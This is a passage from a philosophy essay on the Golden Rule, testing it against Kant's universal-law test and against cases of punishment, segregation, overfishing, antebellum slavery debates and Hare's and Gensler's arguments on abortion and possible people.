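She therefore needs a reason to prefer one way of combining them. Rawls claimed that a person behind the veil had no objective grounds for assuming equal chances. Parfit, following Thomas Nagel, replies that the veil is a thought experiment, so Rawls can describe it however he likes, and equal chances would make people just as impartial. Rawls could reject equal chances because they lead to utilitarianism, which he found unacceptable. But he could not then use his version of the veil to argue against utilitarianism, since he would have chosen it to avoid that result.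 A defender of the Golden Rule has the same difficulty. If the judge adds up losses because she already believes Ray should go to prison, the rule gives her no independent support for that belief.

### An innocent man

All the methods in the table also ignore whether Ray is guilty. Suppose the judge knows that Ray did not commit the burglaries, but that everyone else thinks he did, and that the real burglar will stop if he sees Ray go to prison. Ray would still lose 12 units if imprisoned. If he were let go, he would lose nothing and the three neighbours would lose 15. If the judge wants the smallest total loss, she will imprison a man she knows is innocent.

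A defender of the Golden Rule can say that the judge has forgotten some of the people her decision affects. If the truth came out, everyone would have reason to fear the courts, and their fear would count against the sentence. This is a good reason for real judges to be careful. But the reply makes the wrong done to Ray depend on whether other people find out.

Kant would object that the judge was using Ray merely as a means to protect his neighbours. He would presumably count the duty not to punish the innocent among the strict duties that he thinks the Golden Rule cannot ground. Leibniz's answer explains why the judge may sentence a real burglar despite his objections. But if she only adds up losses, she has no special reason to look for the burglar first. Parfit lists responsibility and desert among the considerations that most people think matter besides the size and number of benefits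 and burdens.

Gensler's formula does better than the totals here. The judge can ask whether she now accepts that a court should imprison her for a crime she did not commit if this would prevent three burglaries. She would probably object, although she accepts prison for burglars. Her attitude depends on guilt, so the result of the test does too. She might also object to leaving an innocent neighbour unprotected, in which case the formula forbids both courses. A judge who cared only about reducing crime could accept her own imprisonment whether she was guilty or innocent, and so pass the test.

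### The hotel owner

Kant's own test avoids Ray's argument because it does not require anyone to imagine being punished. Ray has to consider whether he could will that everyone burgle houses when it suits them, and he could not, since others would burgle his. But someone like Victor, who has little to fear from others acting as he does, might pass, and Parfit shows that the test can excuse much worse conduct for the same reason.

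Parfit imagines a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away black travellers. Kant's test is whether the owner could rationally will that everyone act as he does. In Parfit's example, the owner could, since every hotel owner in the area already excludes black people and this suits him. Some Kantians use a different test, whether he could will that everyone believe such acts permissible. He could will that too, because nobody would turn him away, however many other owners followed his example.

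Under the Golden Rule, he has to imagine arriving at a hotel at night as a black traveller and being told there is no room. Unless he is a fanatic in Hare's sense, he will object. Parfit concludes that in cases like this, we would do better to appeal to the Golden Rule, which Kant "contemptuously dismissed".

A Kantian could describe the owner's act more generally, as excluding people of another race. If everyone did that, black hotel owners would exclude him. But this would not trouble him if there were hardly any black-owned hotels, or if he would never want to stay in one. Parfit gives a similar example about wealth. If rich people who give nothing to the poor describe this as giving nothing to people in the opposite financial position, they can happily will that everyone do the same, because the poor have nothing to give them.

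Parfit argues that Kant's test cannot assume that excluding people is wrong, or that it is irrational to care so little about them. Those assumptions would make it easy to condemn the owner, but the test is supposed to show which acts are wrong. Kant's idea is that an act may be rational for one person and still be wrong because that person could not rationally will it for everyone.

Nagel suggests that Kant meant us to imagine being in everyone else's position, and Rawls suggests that he meant us to choose without knowing who we are. T. M. Scanlon suggests that everyone, not just the agent, must be able to will the principle. The hotel owner would fail all three tests. Parfit thinks Kant had none of them in mind. Kant reminds the self-sufficient man, for example, that he may need help one day, but never tells him to imagine being someone who needs it now. On Parfit's view, Nagel's proposal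 revises Kant's test to make it more like the Golden Rule.

Some Kantians reply that Parfit misunderstands the test. *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012), a blog post, recommends an essay by the philosopher Onora O'Neill as a corrective to Parfit's influence. O'Neill criticises treating universality tests as questions about what people want done by or to everyone. What people want is contingent, whereas Kant's test is about what they can will consistently. If so, it does not matter that the hotel owner likes segregation. But a Kantian still has to find an inconsistency in what he wills. It cannot be that segregation would collapse as a general practice, because it persisted as one.

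An earlier post on the same blog, *Parfit and Kant on Universal Law (II)* (2012), argues that Parfit mistakes a maxim for the intention behind a particular act, when it is an underlying policy that the agent may not be conscious of. It also rejects Parfit's claim that a maxim of killing people whenever it benefits me could become universal, because everyone would have to be constantly on guard and would end up establishing conditions that prevented such attacks. This reply is convincing about killing, since almost anyone can threaten anyone else, but less convincing about the hotel, since the travellers could not threaten the owner with the same treatment.

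Kant's best reply is probably his principle of humanity, which requires us to treat other people as beings who can share the end of our action. A traveller cannot share the owner's end of keeping black people out, so this principle condemns the owner even if nobody could ever do the same to him. Parfit agrees that much of Kant's moral theory would condemn racism. The objection is to the universal-law test, which Kant recommended as the better guide for deciding which acts are wrong.

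Under the principle of humanity, it again matters how an act looks to the person on the receiving end, so Ray can object that he does not share the judge's end of locking him up. Kant would answer that Ray must also think of himself as a lawmaker. A few pages after the footnote, Kant describes an ideal community, the "realm of ends", whose members set aside their personal differences and private ends to make universal laws that they are also subject to. Ray's wish to go home is a private end, and as a lawmaker he would presumably forbid burglary. The judge gave much the same answer when she said that she would accept prison if she became a burglar herself.

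### A thousand fishing boats

Parfit thinks Kant's test does better than the Golden Rule when many people each do a tiny amount of harm, as with pollution, soil erosion and overfishing. Suppose a thousand boats fish in the same bay. An owner who switches to a finer net catches more fish and gains 10 units, but this leaves fewer fish to breed, so each of the thousand owners loses 0.02 units. If they all switch, each gains 10 and loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

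No owner could rationally will that everyone switch to a finer net, so Kant's test forbids switching. The Golden Rule does not clearly forbid it if each owner considers the others one at a time. Hardly anyone would object to losing 0.02 units so that a neighbour could gain 10, and each owner can use this reasoning to justify switching.

Living every life in turn seems to correct this mistake. The thousand owners lose 20 units in total from one finer net, twice what its owner gains, so someone who was going to live all their lives would leave it on shore. But Parfit's argument also covers harms too small for anyone to perceive. If one net makes no difference that any owner could notice, it is doubtful that there are a thousand small losses to add up. A person could live all thousand lives and never tell whether one boat had switched to a finer net. To see what is wrong with the finer nets,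 they would have to imagine all the boats switching, as Kant's test requires.

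## Slavery: the rule cited for and against

A judge who imprisons a burglar and a hotel owner who turns away black travellers both treat others in a way they would hate to be treated. Nearly everyone now thinks the judge is right and the hotel owner is wrong, but Americans before the Civil War had no such agreement about slavery. Opponents argued that slaveholders plainly broke the Golden Rule. Many defenders were Christians who also accepted the rule, and they argued that a slaveholder could follow it.

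### The case against slavery

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned the local Quaker meeting to forbid its members to own slaves. Francis Daniel Pastorius, in *Protest of The Germantown Mennonites Against Slavery*, begins by asking whether anyone would want to be a slave for life. Pastorius, a lawyer who had led a group of German Protestants to the colony five years earlier, reminds his readers how frightened people are at sea when they see a strange ship, in case it is Turkish and the crew sells them into slavery. He then cites the Golden Rule, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are". The argument runs as follows:

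1. We should treat all people as we would want them to treat us, whatever their descent or colour.
2. None of us would be willing for anyone to seize us, sell us for life and separate us from our families.
3. Slave traders do this to Africans, and people who buy from the traders are no better than those who steal.
4. We should therefore stop buying and keeping slaves, and help to set them free.

The settlers' fear of Turkish ships is good evidence for the second premise. Unlike Hare's Nazi, who risked nothing by saying he would accept death, the settlers had crossed an ocean where capture seemed a real danger. Anyone who had feared an unfamiliar ship on that crossing objected to being enslaved himself, whatever he might say about slavery in general.

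Pastorius writes that people ought to have liberty of the body, "except of evil-doers, which is another case." The petitioners could therefore accept prison for burglars, but the Africans on the slave ships had done nothing to deserve capture.

Other opponents of slavery also relied on the rule. The Quaker John Hepburn named it in the title of his 1715 tract against slavery, *The American defence of the Christian golden rule*. Another early American writer, reprinted by the National Humanities Center, appealed to the wishes of the slaves themselves, writing that everyone knows or may know that "this is not the way they would be done unto". This appeal is closer to the Platinum Rule, and it leaves a slaveholder less room to claim that he would not mind being a slave himself.

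Abraham Lincoln gave the shortest version of the argument in *Definition of Democracy*, an undated note that scholars usually assign, by conjecture, to 1858: "As I would not be a slave, so I would not be a master." His editors have found no speech in which he used it. Lincoln does not mention how the master behaves. He objects to being a slave under any owner, so he refuses to be an owner, even a kind one.

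### The case for the kind master

Richard Furman, a Baptist pastor, gave an influential reply in *Exposition of the Views of the Baptists*, which he wrote to the governor of South Carolina in 1823 on behalf of the state's Baptist convention. He was responding to the discovery of an alleged plot by slaves in and around Charleston to rise up against white people, according to Furman University's online exhibition *Furman's Legacy of Slavery*. His defence of slavery later became an important guide for Baptists answering abolitionists, according to Wake Forest University's *Defending the Indefensible*.

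Furman knew that opponents considered the Golden Rule an unanswerable argument. He replied that our desires are no standard under the rule "unless they have a due regard to justice, propriety and the general good". A father, for example, wants his son to obey him, but this does not oblige him to obey his son. Furman also argued that the rule, as a matter of justice, requires a master to do only what he could consistently wish for if he were a slave and had to remain one. His argument has five steps:

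1. A wish counts under the Golden Rule only if it is just, proper and compatible with the general good.
2. The Bible permits slavery, and God's law never permits anything immoral.
3. Slavery is therefore just, so a slave's wish for freedom does not oblige his master to free him.
4. The wishes that do count are those a slave could have satisfied while remaining a slave, such as wishes for food and protection.
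5. A master who satisfies these wishes follows the rule.

On this view, masters still have duties under the rule. Furman University reports that he denied masters any right to inflict cruel punishments or require unreasonable work, and thought they owed slaves the necessities "proper to their condition as servants". But he allowed masters to punish slaves for neglecting their duties, and he thought it unjust to claim freedom as a right.

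The first premise resembles the repairs to the rule that Augustine and Leibniz discussed, and opponents of slavery could hardly reject it altogether, since Pastorius himself made an exception for evil-doers. But applying it requires an account of justice. If slavery is unjust, a slave's wish for freedom passes Furman's test and the master's wish to keep him fails it. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Furman draws from his reading of the Bible.

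Furman's comparison with a father defeats the literal reading, on which anyone who wants to be obeyed must obey others. On the same-situation reading, the father must ask whether he accepts having had to take orders from his own father as a boy. Most fathers probably do. The rule therefore permits some unequal relationships, but to show that it permits slavery, Furman would need a slaveholder who accepted slavery for himself just as readily.

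### Whether the rule would abolish every inequality

Another Baptist pastor, Thornton Stringfellow, argued in *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841) that the Golden Rule means the same as the command in Leviticus to love your neighbour as yourself. The law of Moses included that command but also permitted buying slaves from neighbouring peoples. Stringfellow concluded that, since God could not have overlooked a contradiction in his own law, the rule governs how masters and slaves treat each other and cannot abolish the relationship.

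This argument will convince only someone who believes that God approved of everything the law of Moses permitted. A believer might answer that a law can regulate a practice without endorsing it.

In the second argument, which does not depend on the Bible, Stringfellow wrote that if the Golden Rule abolished slavery, it would for the same reason "level all inequalities in human condition". He could not see why a master was less able to follow the rule than a husband, whose wife was subject to him in everything.

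But the same-situation reading applies to each inequality separately. A restaurant manager can accept that, if she were a waiter, someone else would decide which tables she served. She could still go home after her shift or resign, but she would object to being owned. Stringfellow himself defined slavery as holding people as property without their consent, to buy and sell forever "together with the increase" (their children), and hardly anyone who accepts a boss would accept that.

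Lincoln's note also allows for degrees, since he thought whatever differed from his principle was undemocratic only "to the extent of the difference". An employer with some power over his workers would depart from the principle much less than a slaveholder would.

Stringfellow's comparison with marriage now works against him. He could use a husband's authority to support a master's because he expected his readers to accept a husband's authority without question. A husband today who imagines being subject to his wife in everything will probably object to that too. If so, the comparison gives the husband a reason to reject such a marriage rather than to accept slavery.

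### Keeping the role fixed

Both sides agree that a master should imagine being a slave, but they disagree about what he should then ask himself. Furman thinks he should ask how he would want his master to treat him, given that he has to remain a slave, while Pastorius and Lincoln think he should ask whether he would accept being a slave at all.

Furman's approach is often sensible. If the restaurant manager has to change a waiter's shifts at short notice, she can ask how she would want a manager to break the news. Neither disputes that managers may arrange shifts, so she doesn't need to reconsider her job every time she uses the rule.

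When people dispute the role itself, however, keeping it fixed assumes an answer to the main question. Nobody can "consistently" wish to be free while remaining a slave, so Furman's formula excludes the wish for freedom before the master imagines himself in the slave's place. A burglar who has decided to rob a house could use the same method. He asks how he would want a burglar to treat him and leaves the wedding photographs behind, which is better than some burglars do, but he never asks whether he should rob the house.

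Furman would reply that burglary is unlawful, whereas the Bible permits slavery. That difference may explain why he keeps one role fixed and not the other, but the reply again relies on his second premise. Since Furman does not let the imagined reversal count against slavery, it does not support slavery either.

Pastorius also applied role reversal to the use of force. If the slaves fought for their freedom, he asked, would they not have as much right to do so as their masters had to keep them enslaved? Furman called such attempts wicked. His version of the rule allowed no other answer, because it keeps the slave's role fixed, and a slave who fights for freedom refuses to stay in that role.

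Stringfellow acknowledged that slaves were not content with this role. He notes that Job longs for the grave because there "the servant is free from his master," and takes this as proof that the servant was a slave, since a hired man could leave but a slave usually had no relief except death. Elsewhere he explains why Paul tells slaves to give their masters "all honour", when the commandment about parents just says "honour". Human nature, he thinks, inclines children to obey the command and slaves to resist it. Stringfellow could therefore imagine a slave's point of view well enough to see that slaves wanted to be free, but he still thought they had a duty to submit.

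### Whether the argument assumes equality

On the same-situation reading, a slaveholder imagines being a particular slave, with that person's family, fear of being sold and wish to leave. He asks himself whether he now accepts that someone would keep him enslaved in that situation. If he objects, the rule forbids him to keep that person enslaved.

He does not need to believe in racial equality to use this test. Suppose he thinks that only people of African descent may be slaves. He has to imagine having African ancestors, just as Hare's creditor had to imagine being the debtor, with the debtor's characteristics. If he would object even then, his principle does not protect him from inconsistency. This is a considerable advantage, because opponents of slavery most needed to persuade people who denied that the races were equal.

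However, he must regard the slave as someone to whom the rule applies. Pastorius included people of every descent and colour, but other readers have understood "others" more narrowly. Furman could not easily leave slaves out, because he had remarked that "though they are slaves, they are also men", with immortal souls (quoted by Furman University).

The slaveholder also has to imagine the slave's situation accurately. Furman thought that emancipation would not make slaves happier as a group, and that a well-treated slave lived at least as well as the free poor of other countries. A slaveholder who believes this will imagine a much less objectionable life. But the dispute is partly about facts, and Furman's account fits poorly with his reason for writing, which was that white people in Charleston believed slaves had planned a revolt.

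A slaveholder could ask his slaves whether they wanted to be free instead of imagining their answer, but they would have good reason not to tell him the truth. He would learn more from those who had escaped.

Furman claimed that Africans had become slaves "by their own consent", because they fought wars in Africa and tried to enslave their enemies. Pastorius had heard that most came against their will and that many were stolen. Furman's claim looks like a Golden Rule argument against the slaves, that people who enslave others cannot consistently object to being enslaved. But losing the standing to complain is different from consenting. The argument also does not apply to captives who never enslaved anyone, or to children born in South Carolina.

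Finally, the rule counts against slavery only if the slaveholder would object to being enslaved himself. He might say, "If I were a slave, I would accept it as God's will." If he meant it, he would pass the test as consistently as Hare's fanatic, and an opponent would need another premise, such as that people have a right to freedom. Probably few slaveholders would have kept saying this if a Turkish ship had been about to capture and enslave them.

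The general reading is less helpful to opponents of slavery. A slaveholder wants others to respect his control over his own life, and if he applies this standard to slaves, he has to free them. But Furman could describe the standard differently and say that he wants everyone, including himself, to perform the duties of their station.

### The Confucian version

The *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, has a version of the Golden Rule based on such duties. In chapter 13 Confucius says that he has not yet managed to serve his father as he would want his son to serve him, his ruler as he would want a minister to serve him, or his elder brother as he would want a younger brother to serve him. Nor has he managed to be the first to treat his friends as he would want them to treat him.

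This version requires a man to compare two relationships of the same kind in which he has opposite roles, not to imagine being his own father. If he wishes his son would listen to him, he learns that he should listen to his father. He need not obey his son, so Furman's example causes no difficulty.

Scholars disagree about whether Confucian versions of the rule limit hierarchy or preserve it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Confucius stated the rule in apparently universal terms and connected it with something like compassion. Later Confucians increasingly interpreted it through existing conventions, with strict obligations for each role and up to a thousand ritual directives for daily life. The Encyclopedia calls the result "status quoism", in which each social station receives its proper portion. In *Quotes from The Golden Rule*, Jeffrey Wattles finds a broader idea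 in the Chinese sources, in which people extend feelings from one relationship to a similar one and identify with others as members of a universal family.

The two accounts may partly describe different periods and texts. Chapter 13 gives some support to each. Three of its four relationships are unequal and Confucius questions none of them, but he also uses his experience of one role to guide how he should act in the other. The *Great Learning*, another Confucian classic, has a similar comparison, in which people with power must not treat their inferiors in ways they dislike in their superiors. A harsh official can learn from this to be gentler, though he is less likely to conclude that he should not be an official.

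The comparison works best when people can occupy both roles. A boy who obeys his father may later have children and can then judge the relationship from both sides. Under hereditary slavery, the master has never been a slave, and the slave's children will be slaves too.

Christian defenders of slavery could point to one relationship in which the master was the inferior, his relationship with God. Stringfellow quotes Paul's advice that masters should stop threatening their slaves because they too have a master in heaven. A slaveholder could ask how he wants God to treat him, and show his slaves the same mercy. But a believer accepts God's authority because he thinks God is perfectly wise and good, and he has no such reason to accept the authority of a human master, who might sell his children to pay a debt.

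### Existing norms and special pleading

The slavery dispute supports the charge that the Golden Rule merely repeats norms people already hold. Furman's list of a master's duties was close to what a respectable slaveholder already believed, and Stringfellow relied on his readers' views about marriage. Wattles, who defends the rule, observes that it tends to summarise the moral tradition of the person advocating it.

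Most Quakers who heard of the Germantown petition did not change their practice. About half of the Quakers owned slaves, and the local meeting, unable to settle the question, sent the petition to the Philadelphia Quarterly Meeting, which passed it on to the Yearly Meeting in Burlington, New Jersey. According to the National Park Service, the Yearly Meeting voted not to take a stand for or against slavery. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting banned its members from owning slaves in 1776, eighty-eight years after the petition. The Quakers had known the Golden Rule all that time, so knowing it was not enough to end slaveholding among them.

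Pastorius, however, started from norms his readers already accepted, such as the bans on theft and adultery, rather than from a local norm about slavery. People who accepted these bans were buying stolen human beings and taking wives from their husbands to give them to other men. The rule gave his readers a reason to apply the bans to the enslaved people they had left out.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a small-group norm that people can follow through accepted conventions, but also suggests that they can use it to judge whether a convention is legitimate. These two uses would have conflicted in Germantown, where a settler could have bought a slave with a clear conscience if he followed the conventions of his slave-owning neighbours, but not if he used the rule to judge those conventions.

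Even if the rule cannot supply every premise, it can expose special pleading, or claiming an exemption that you would refuse to others in the same position. A slaveholder who thinks it would be wrong for Turks to enslave him has to explain what makes his own case different. He might answer that his victims are black, but then he must imagine being black. If he answers that he bought his slaves from someone else, a Turkish buyer could say the same. He can become consistent either by freeing his slaves or by no longer objecting to Turks enslaving him.

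Furman and Stringfellow's explanation was that the Bible permitted slavery. If a Turkish captor replied that his own religion permitted it too, they would have to argue that only the Bible's permission counted. The Golden Rule does not settle whether they were right, but it does show that their defence depended on this claim. A slaveholder who did not believe that God had authorised slavery could not use the same defence.

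Pastorius used the rule in much the same way. He asked anyone who thought Christians were free to treat people like this to explain why, since nobody had yet done so, but he did not claim to have refuted every possible defence of slavery. The Yearly Meeting voted without answering his question.

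## Abortion and people who do not yet exist

Furman admitted that slaves were people, and they could have told him what they wanted if they had been free to speak. An embryo has no wishes yet, and if the pregnancy ends early, nobody will ever exist who could say whether it should have continued. Hare (1975) argued in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* that the rule still gives people a reason not to end a pregnancy, though other reasons can often outweigh it.

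Hare thought abortion raises a moral problem mainly because a fetus will probably grow into a person like the rest of us. If doctors knew that it would miscarry anyway, he thought, little of the problem would remain. He refused to begin by asking whether a fetus is already a person, because he thought the word "person" was vague at the edges. Suppose a law bans wheeled vehicles from a park and someone arrives on roller skates. A judge cannot find out whether the ban covers skates by examining them more closely; she has to decide how the law should treat them. In the same way, Hare thought, anyone who calls a fetus a person in order to forbid killing it has already made the moral decision.

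### From wishing to being glad

Hare reaches his conclusion by changing the wording of the rule twice:

1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. A difference of tense cannot matter morally, so we should do to others as we wish they had done to us.
3. It cannot matter either whether they actually did it, so we should do to others what we are glad they did to us.
4. We are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth.
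5. Other things being equal, we should therefore not end a pregnancy that would produce someone who was glad to be alive.

The change of tense seems harmless. A man who wishes someone had taught him to swim as a boy has as much reason to teach his son as he would if he still hoped for lessons himself.

The third step is less secure, because people are often glad of things they had no claim to. Gensler (1986), in *A Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, calls Hare's wording defective for this reason. Someone who is glad that his parents gave him hundreds of presents every Christmas may have to accept that it would be good to do the same in similar circumstances, but he does not have to accept that it is his duty.

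Wishing beforehand can lead to the same mistake, as Clara found when she asked what she would like in Dev's place. Whether someone is glad afterwards also depends on how things turned out. A woman may be glad that her father's employer sacked him unfairly, because the family then moved to the town where she met her husband, but it does not follow that she should sack anyone unfairly. Hare could answer that other things were not equal, since the sacking hurt her father. But there is no duty to give the Christmas presents either, even though they hurt nobody.

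### Objecting to one's own abortion

Gensler asks about consent instead of gladness. To be consistent, people who think abortion is normally permissible must consent to the idea of having been aborted themselves in normal circumstances, and Gensler expects that most people do not. A fetus's inability to object makes no difference, because the test concerns a person's present attitude, as it did when Ruth was deciding whether to stop Martin.

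To show that the rule can apply to a fetus, Gensler imagines a pregnant woman considering a drug that is harmless to her but would blind her child for life. Nearly everyone would object to their own mother having taken it, however early in the pregnancy. They can object without first deciding whether the fetus was already the same person as them, because the drug would have left them blind today either way. Gensler then replaces the drug with one that kills the fetus.

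A critic can reply that the first drug leaves a blind person behind and the second leaves nobody. Gensler answers by asking people whether they consent to someone having killed them yesterday, at the age of five, at one day old or before birth. In each case they would not be alive now, so it would be strange to object to every killing except the last. The critic might say that a five-year-old wants to go on living and a fetus does not. But a day-old baby probably has no such wish either, so this answer also weakens the case against killing babies.

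Wilson (1988), in *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, doubts that anyone can consent to the past. If a thief took $10 from my pocket yesterday, it makes no sense for me to consent or refuse today. Wilson adds that putting sugar in his coffee is not morally wrong, yet he might not consent to it because he dislikes sweet coffee. Gensler later explained that being unwilling means objecting, as in the chess example, and this answers both points. I can object today to yesterday's theft, and Wilson can dislike the sugar without objecting to it on moral grounds.

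But this explanation weakens the argument against abortion. Suppose a woman learns that her mother, at nineteen, ill and alone, nearly ended the pregnancy. She might say, "I'm very glad you didn't, but you'd have done nothing wrong." She loves her life and has no bizarre desires, and she passes the test.

Hare considered this answer when he revised his argument in *Un enfoque kantiano sobre el aborto* (1990). He imagines going back in time to advise his mother as she decides whether to have an abortion. Since he values his life, he will not tell her that she ought to have one. He could tell her that she ought not to, or he could say that it would not be wrong but ask her please not to do it. He sets this last answer aside because it raises difficulties too large for the essay, and says that to give her positive moral advice, he must choose between "you ought" and "you ought not". But "it's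 up to you" is also moral advice, and many people would want to give it. If Hare may give it too, his being glad to exist shows that he would ask his mother not to have an abortion, but it does not show that she owed him this.

### The mother and the next child

Leila is twenty-four, halfway through a nursing course and eight weeks pregnant. She would like to have a child when she is thirty, but if she has this one, she will not have another.

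Hare thinks opponents of abortion overlook the later child, who would also be glad to be alive. Since Leila cannot have both children, she cannot do for each what she is glad her parents did for her. Hare therefore extends the rule again, so that Leila imagines living every life in turn, as the judge could when sentencing Ray. But some of those lives may never happen.

Suppose a happy life is worth 100 units, the later child has a 50 per cent chance of being born, and continuing the pregnancy leaves Leila 20 units worse off. These numbers are invented, but Hare puts the chance that a normal pregnancy will produce a living child at about 80 per cent. Each row after the first changes one of these assumptions.

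| Case | Value of continuing | Value of ending | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 | Continue |
| The later child is 70 per cent likely | 80 − 20 = 60 | 70 | End |
| Continuing would cost Leila 40 units | 80 − 40 = 40 | 50 | End |
| This child's life would be worth only 60 units | 48 − 20 = 28 | 50 | End |
| Leila will never have another child | 80 − 20 = 60 | 0 | Continue |

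The fourth case resembles Hare's own example of a woman who caught rubella during pregnancy. The child she is carrying would have a severe disability, and her next child probably would not. The claim that the first child would be less glad to be alive is a prediction, and people who grew up with the same disability might dispute it.

Hare concludes that there is a general presumption against abortion, but that good reasons rebut it fairly easily. He thinks this should satisfy liberals, because the mother's interests will usually outweigh the presumption. That is plausible when the interests of the two possible children roughly cancel out. But if Leila wants no children at all, this method permits her to end the pregnancy only if continuing it would harm her by more than 80 units, or four fifths of a happy life.

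The result would change if a child born to another family would in some sense replace hers. In 1975 Hare admitted that this demographic question baffled him. By 1990 he thought another child would probably be born instead, in this family or another. If so, the zero in the last row is too low, but Leila cannot know by how much.

Gensler's argument leaves Leila out, much as Ray's argument left out the householders. The formula also applies to a legislator who wants to ban abortion, since a ban is a way of treating pregnant women. He has to ask whether he is willing for the state to make him continue a pregnancy if he were in Leila's situation. If he objects to this, and also to his own mother having had an abortion, then under the formula he may neither ban abortion nor allow it until he changes one of these attitudes. Hare's later essay proposes that everyone with an interest in the decision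 should influence it in proportion to the strength of that interest. The mother would have the most influence, but the father, the possible child and a doctor with moral objections would also have some.

### A duty to conceive

If Hare is glad that his mother did not have an abortion, he is also glad that his parents had sex without contraception. He accepts that the extended rule therefore creates a duty to have children as well as a duty not to abort them. Some people think a fetus is different because it already exists in one place, whereas the egg and sperm are still apart. Hare replies that if he has a duty to open a door that needs two keys, it makes no difference that one key is already in the lock and the other is in his trouser pocket.

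He still thinks abortion is more serious than contraception. A fetus is much more likely to become an adult than any single act of sex is to produce one. A couple who do not conceive now may conceive five minutes later, whereas an abortion delays the next child for longer. Parents may also have become attached to the fetus.

The duty to have children stops when another person would reduce everyone else's total well-being by more than he gained. Suppose a village has 100 people, each with a well-being of 10 units, and a newcomer would have 8. If crowding lowered each villager's well-being by 0.05 units, the villagers would lose 5 units in total and the newcomer would gain 8. Someone who had to live all the lives in turn would therefore add the newcomer, even though average well-being would fall. If crowding lowered each villager's well-being by 0.1 units, the total loss would be 10 and the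 newcomer should not be born. Hare expected this method to lead to a fairly restrictive population policy.

Gensler tries to avoid the duty altogether. He at first disapproves of the idea of his parents not having conceived him. But he cannot will that nobody ever prevent conception, because this would produce an overcrowded world of starving people. He therefore changes his mind and hesitantly accepts that his parents could have conceived someone else a month later instead. He sees no such obstacle to willing a general ban on abortion.

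Wilson objects that this reasoning relies on consequences, although Gensler presented it as an argument from consistency. The starving world would result from people having as many children as they could, not just from a ban on contraception. Wilson also imagines a world without contraception, where every act of sex produces a child and people who abstain die. A ban on abortion would overcrowd that world, so the difference between abortion and contraception depends on the facts. A milder duty, such as having two children, would not lead to overcrowding, and Gensler gives no reason to reject it.

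In 1990 Hare conceded that any strong reason he had found against abortion applied equally to contraception and even to abstinence. This makes his position consistent, but few opponents of abortion would welcome an argument that also counts against abstinence.

### Whether a person who never exists loses anything

One objection is that people who never exist cannot lose anything, so nobody can owe it to them to create them. Hare replied in 1975 that this would make wrongdoing too easy to avoid, because an abortion would ensure that the person it might have wronged never existed. He also imagined people releasing so much radioactive material that the next generation was half the size it would have been. He thought it would be strange to say that this treats the next generation badly but that making everybody sterile does not.

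But people in a small generation can have other complaints, such as that the radiation made them ill. If everyone became sterile, people who had wanted children would have a complaint. Neither case shows that children who were never born would have one.

Hare tried to avoid this problem by imagining a conversation with his mother. He exists, so he can judge what she should have done, and universalizability requires him to judge Leila's case the same way if the circumstances are the same. This removes possible people from the argument's premises but not from its conclusion, because if Leila has an abortion, nobody will ever be in the position from which Hare spoke to his mother.

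According to *Possible People*, causing someone to exist can be good for that person without being better for him, because there is usually no alternative in which he exists and is worse off. The paper allows for exceptions when the same possible person could have either of two lives. On this view, Hare can be glad that he was born without claiming that he would otherwise have lost something. It remains open whether people have a duty to provide a good that nobody would miss.

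Hare applies his argument even to people who are not glad to have been born. He says they still wish that nobody had aborted them if they had been going to be glad, so they too have a reason not to abort someone who would be glad to have been born. Most of them may well have this wish, but someone who thought no life was worth starting would not. The argument would not bind that person, just as the earlier one did not bind Hare's fanatic.

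The argument also gives parents a reason not to conceive a child who would suffer so much that he regretted being born. This conclusion is easier to accept than a duty to create happy people, because the suffering child would exist and could object to what his parents did.

That suggests restricting role reversal to the positions of those who will exist if the person deciding acts as she intends. Leila could then end her pregnancy without wronging a future child, and a couple would have no duty to conceive. But every couple who have a child take some risk that he will be miserable. Under this restriction, that risk would always give them a reason not to have him, while the much larger chance that he would be glad to be alive would give them no reason to have him.

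*The golden rule*, an essay on the blog Rational Altruist (Christiano, 2014), includes possible people instead. Christiano applies the rule to people's preferences for coming into existence, and treats these as he would treat his own. He thinks this explains why his moral intuitions give unusual weight to numbers, to future generations and to creating people. He also acknowledges a possible problem with how to treat the preferences of people who do not exist and may never exist.

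*Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a dialogue on the website Cold Takes, raises the same doubt. One speaker wants to help the enormous number of people who do not yet exist. The other asks whether it makes sense to talk about what those people would say about getting a chance to exist, and whether this view implies that a larger population is better. The first speaker agrees that it implies this.

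Before people exist, they have no preference to exist. Christiano could appeal to what possible people would prefer if they existed, but every happy child that any couple could have had would also prefer to exist, and almost none of those children will ever be born. The general reading of the Golden Rule is easier to apply here. I want others to take account of the wishes I have or will have, so I should consider the people who will live with my pollution in a hundred years, even though I cannot know who they are. On this reading, I do not have to consider wishes that nobody will ever have.

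### Who counts as "others"

Wilson asks whether, under Gensler's principle, someone who thinks it is all right to abort a mouse fetus must consent to their own mother having aborted them. To avoid this implication, Gensler has to limit the principle to persons, or to persons and whatever will develop into them. The first limit may exclude human fetuses and the second includes them, so choosing a limit settles much of the dispute before anyone imagines being in another's place.

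Species alone does not seem to be the right limit. The philosopher Michael Tooley imagined a drug that would give a kitten embryo a human mind, and thought killing the embryo would still be permissible after it received the drug. Hare replied that if he learned he had once been such a kitten, he would be just as glad that nobody had killed it.

The Sutrakritanga, a Jain scripture, has a version of the Golden Rule that covers all creatures, so it includes the mouse and the human embryo whether or not either is a person. It does not clearly include the child Leila might have at thirty, because that child does not exist yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional societies usually understood "others" far more narrowly, as a person's own peers.

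A rule that covers all creatures must still allow people to eat. Jains regard plants as living beings too, but they rank living beings by their number of senses, and plants rank lowest because they have only touch. This ranking lets a Jain eat lentils but refuse chicken. Nobody could work out the ranking just from knowing that the rule covers all creatures.

Role reversal can help a little in deciding whom to include. I find something to object to when I imagine being a mouse in a trap, but nothing when I imagine being a stove, as Hare once did. In Hare's view, a fetus that is not yet conscious has no morally relevant present properties that an oyster or a worm lacks. If Leila imagines only its present state, she will find no more to object to than she would as a stove, but she may find a great deal if she imagines the eighty years that might follow. She cannot learn from the word "others"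 which of these to imagine.

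## The 1993 Declaration Toward a Global Ethic: agreement as evidence

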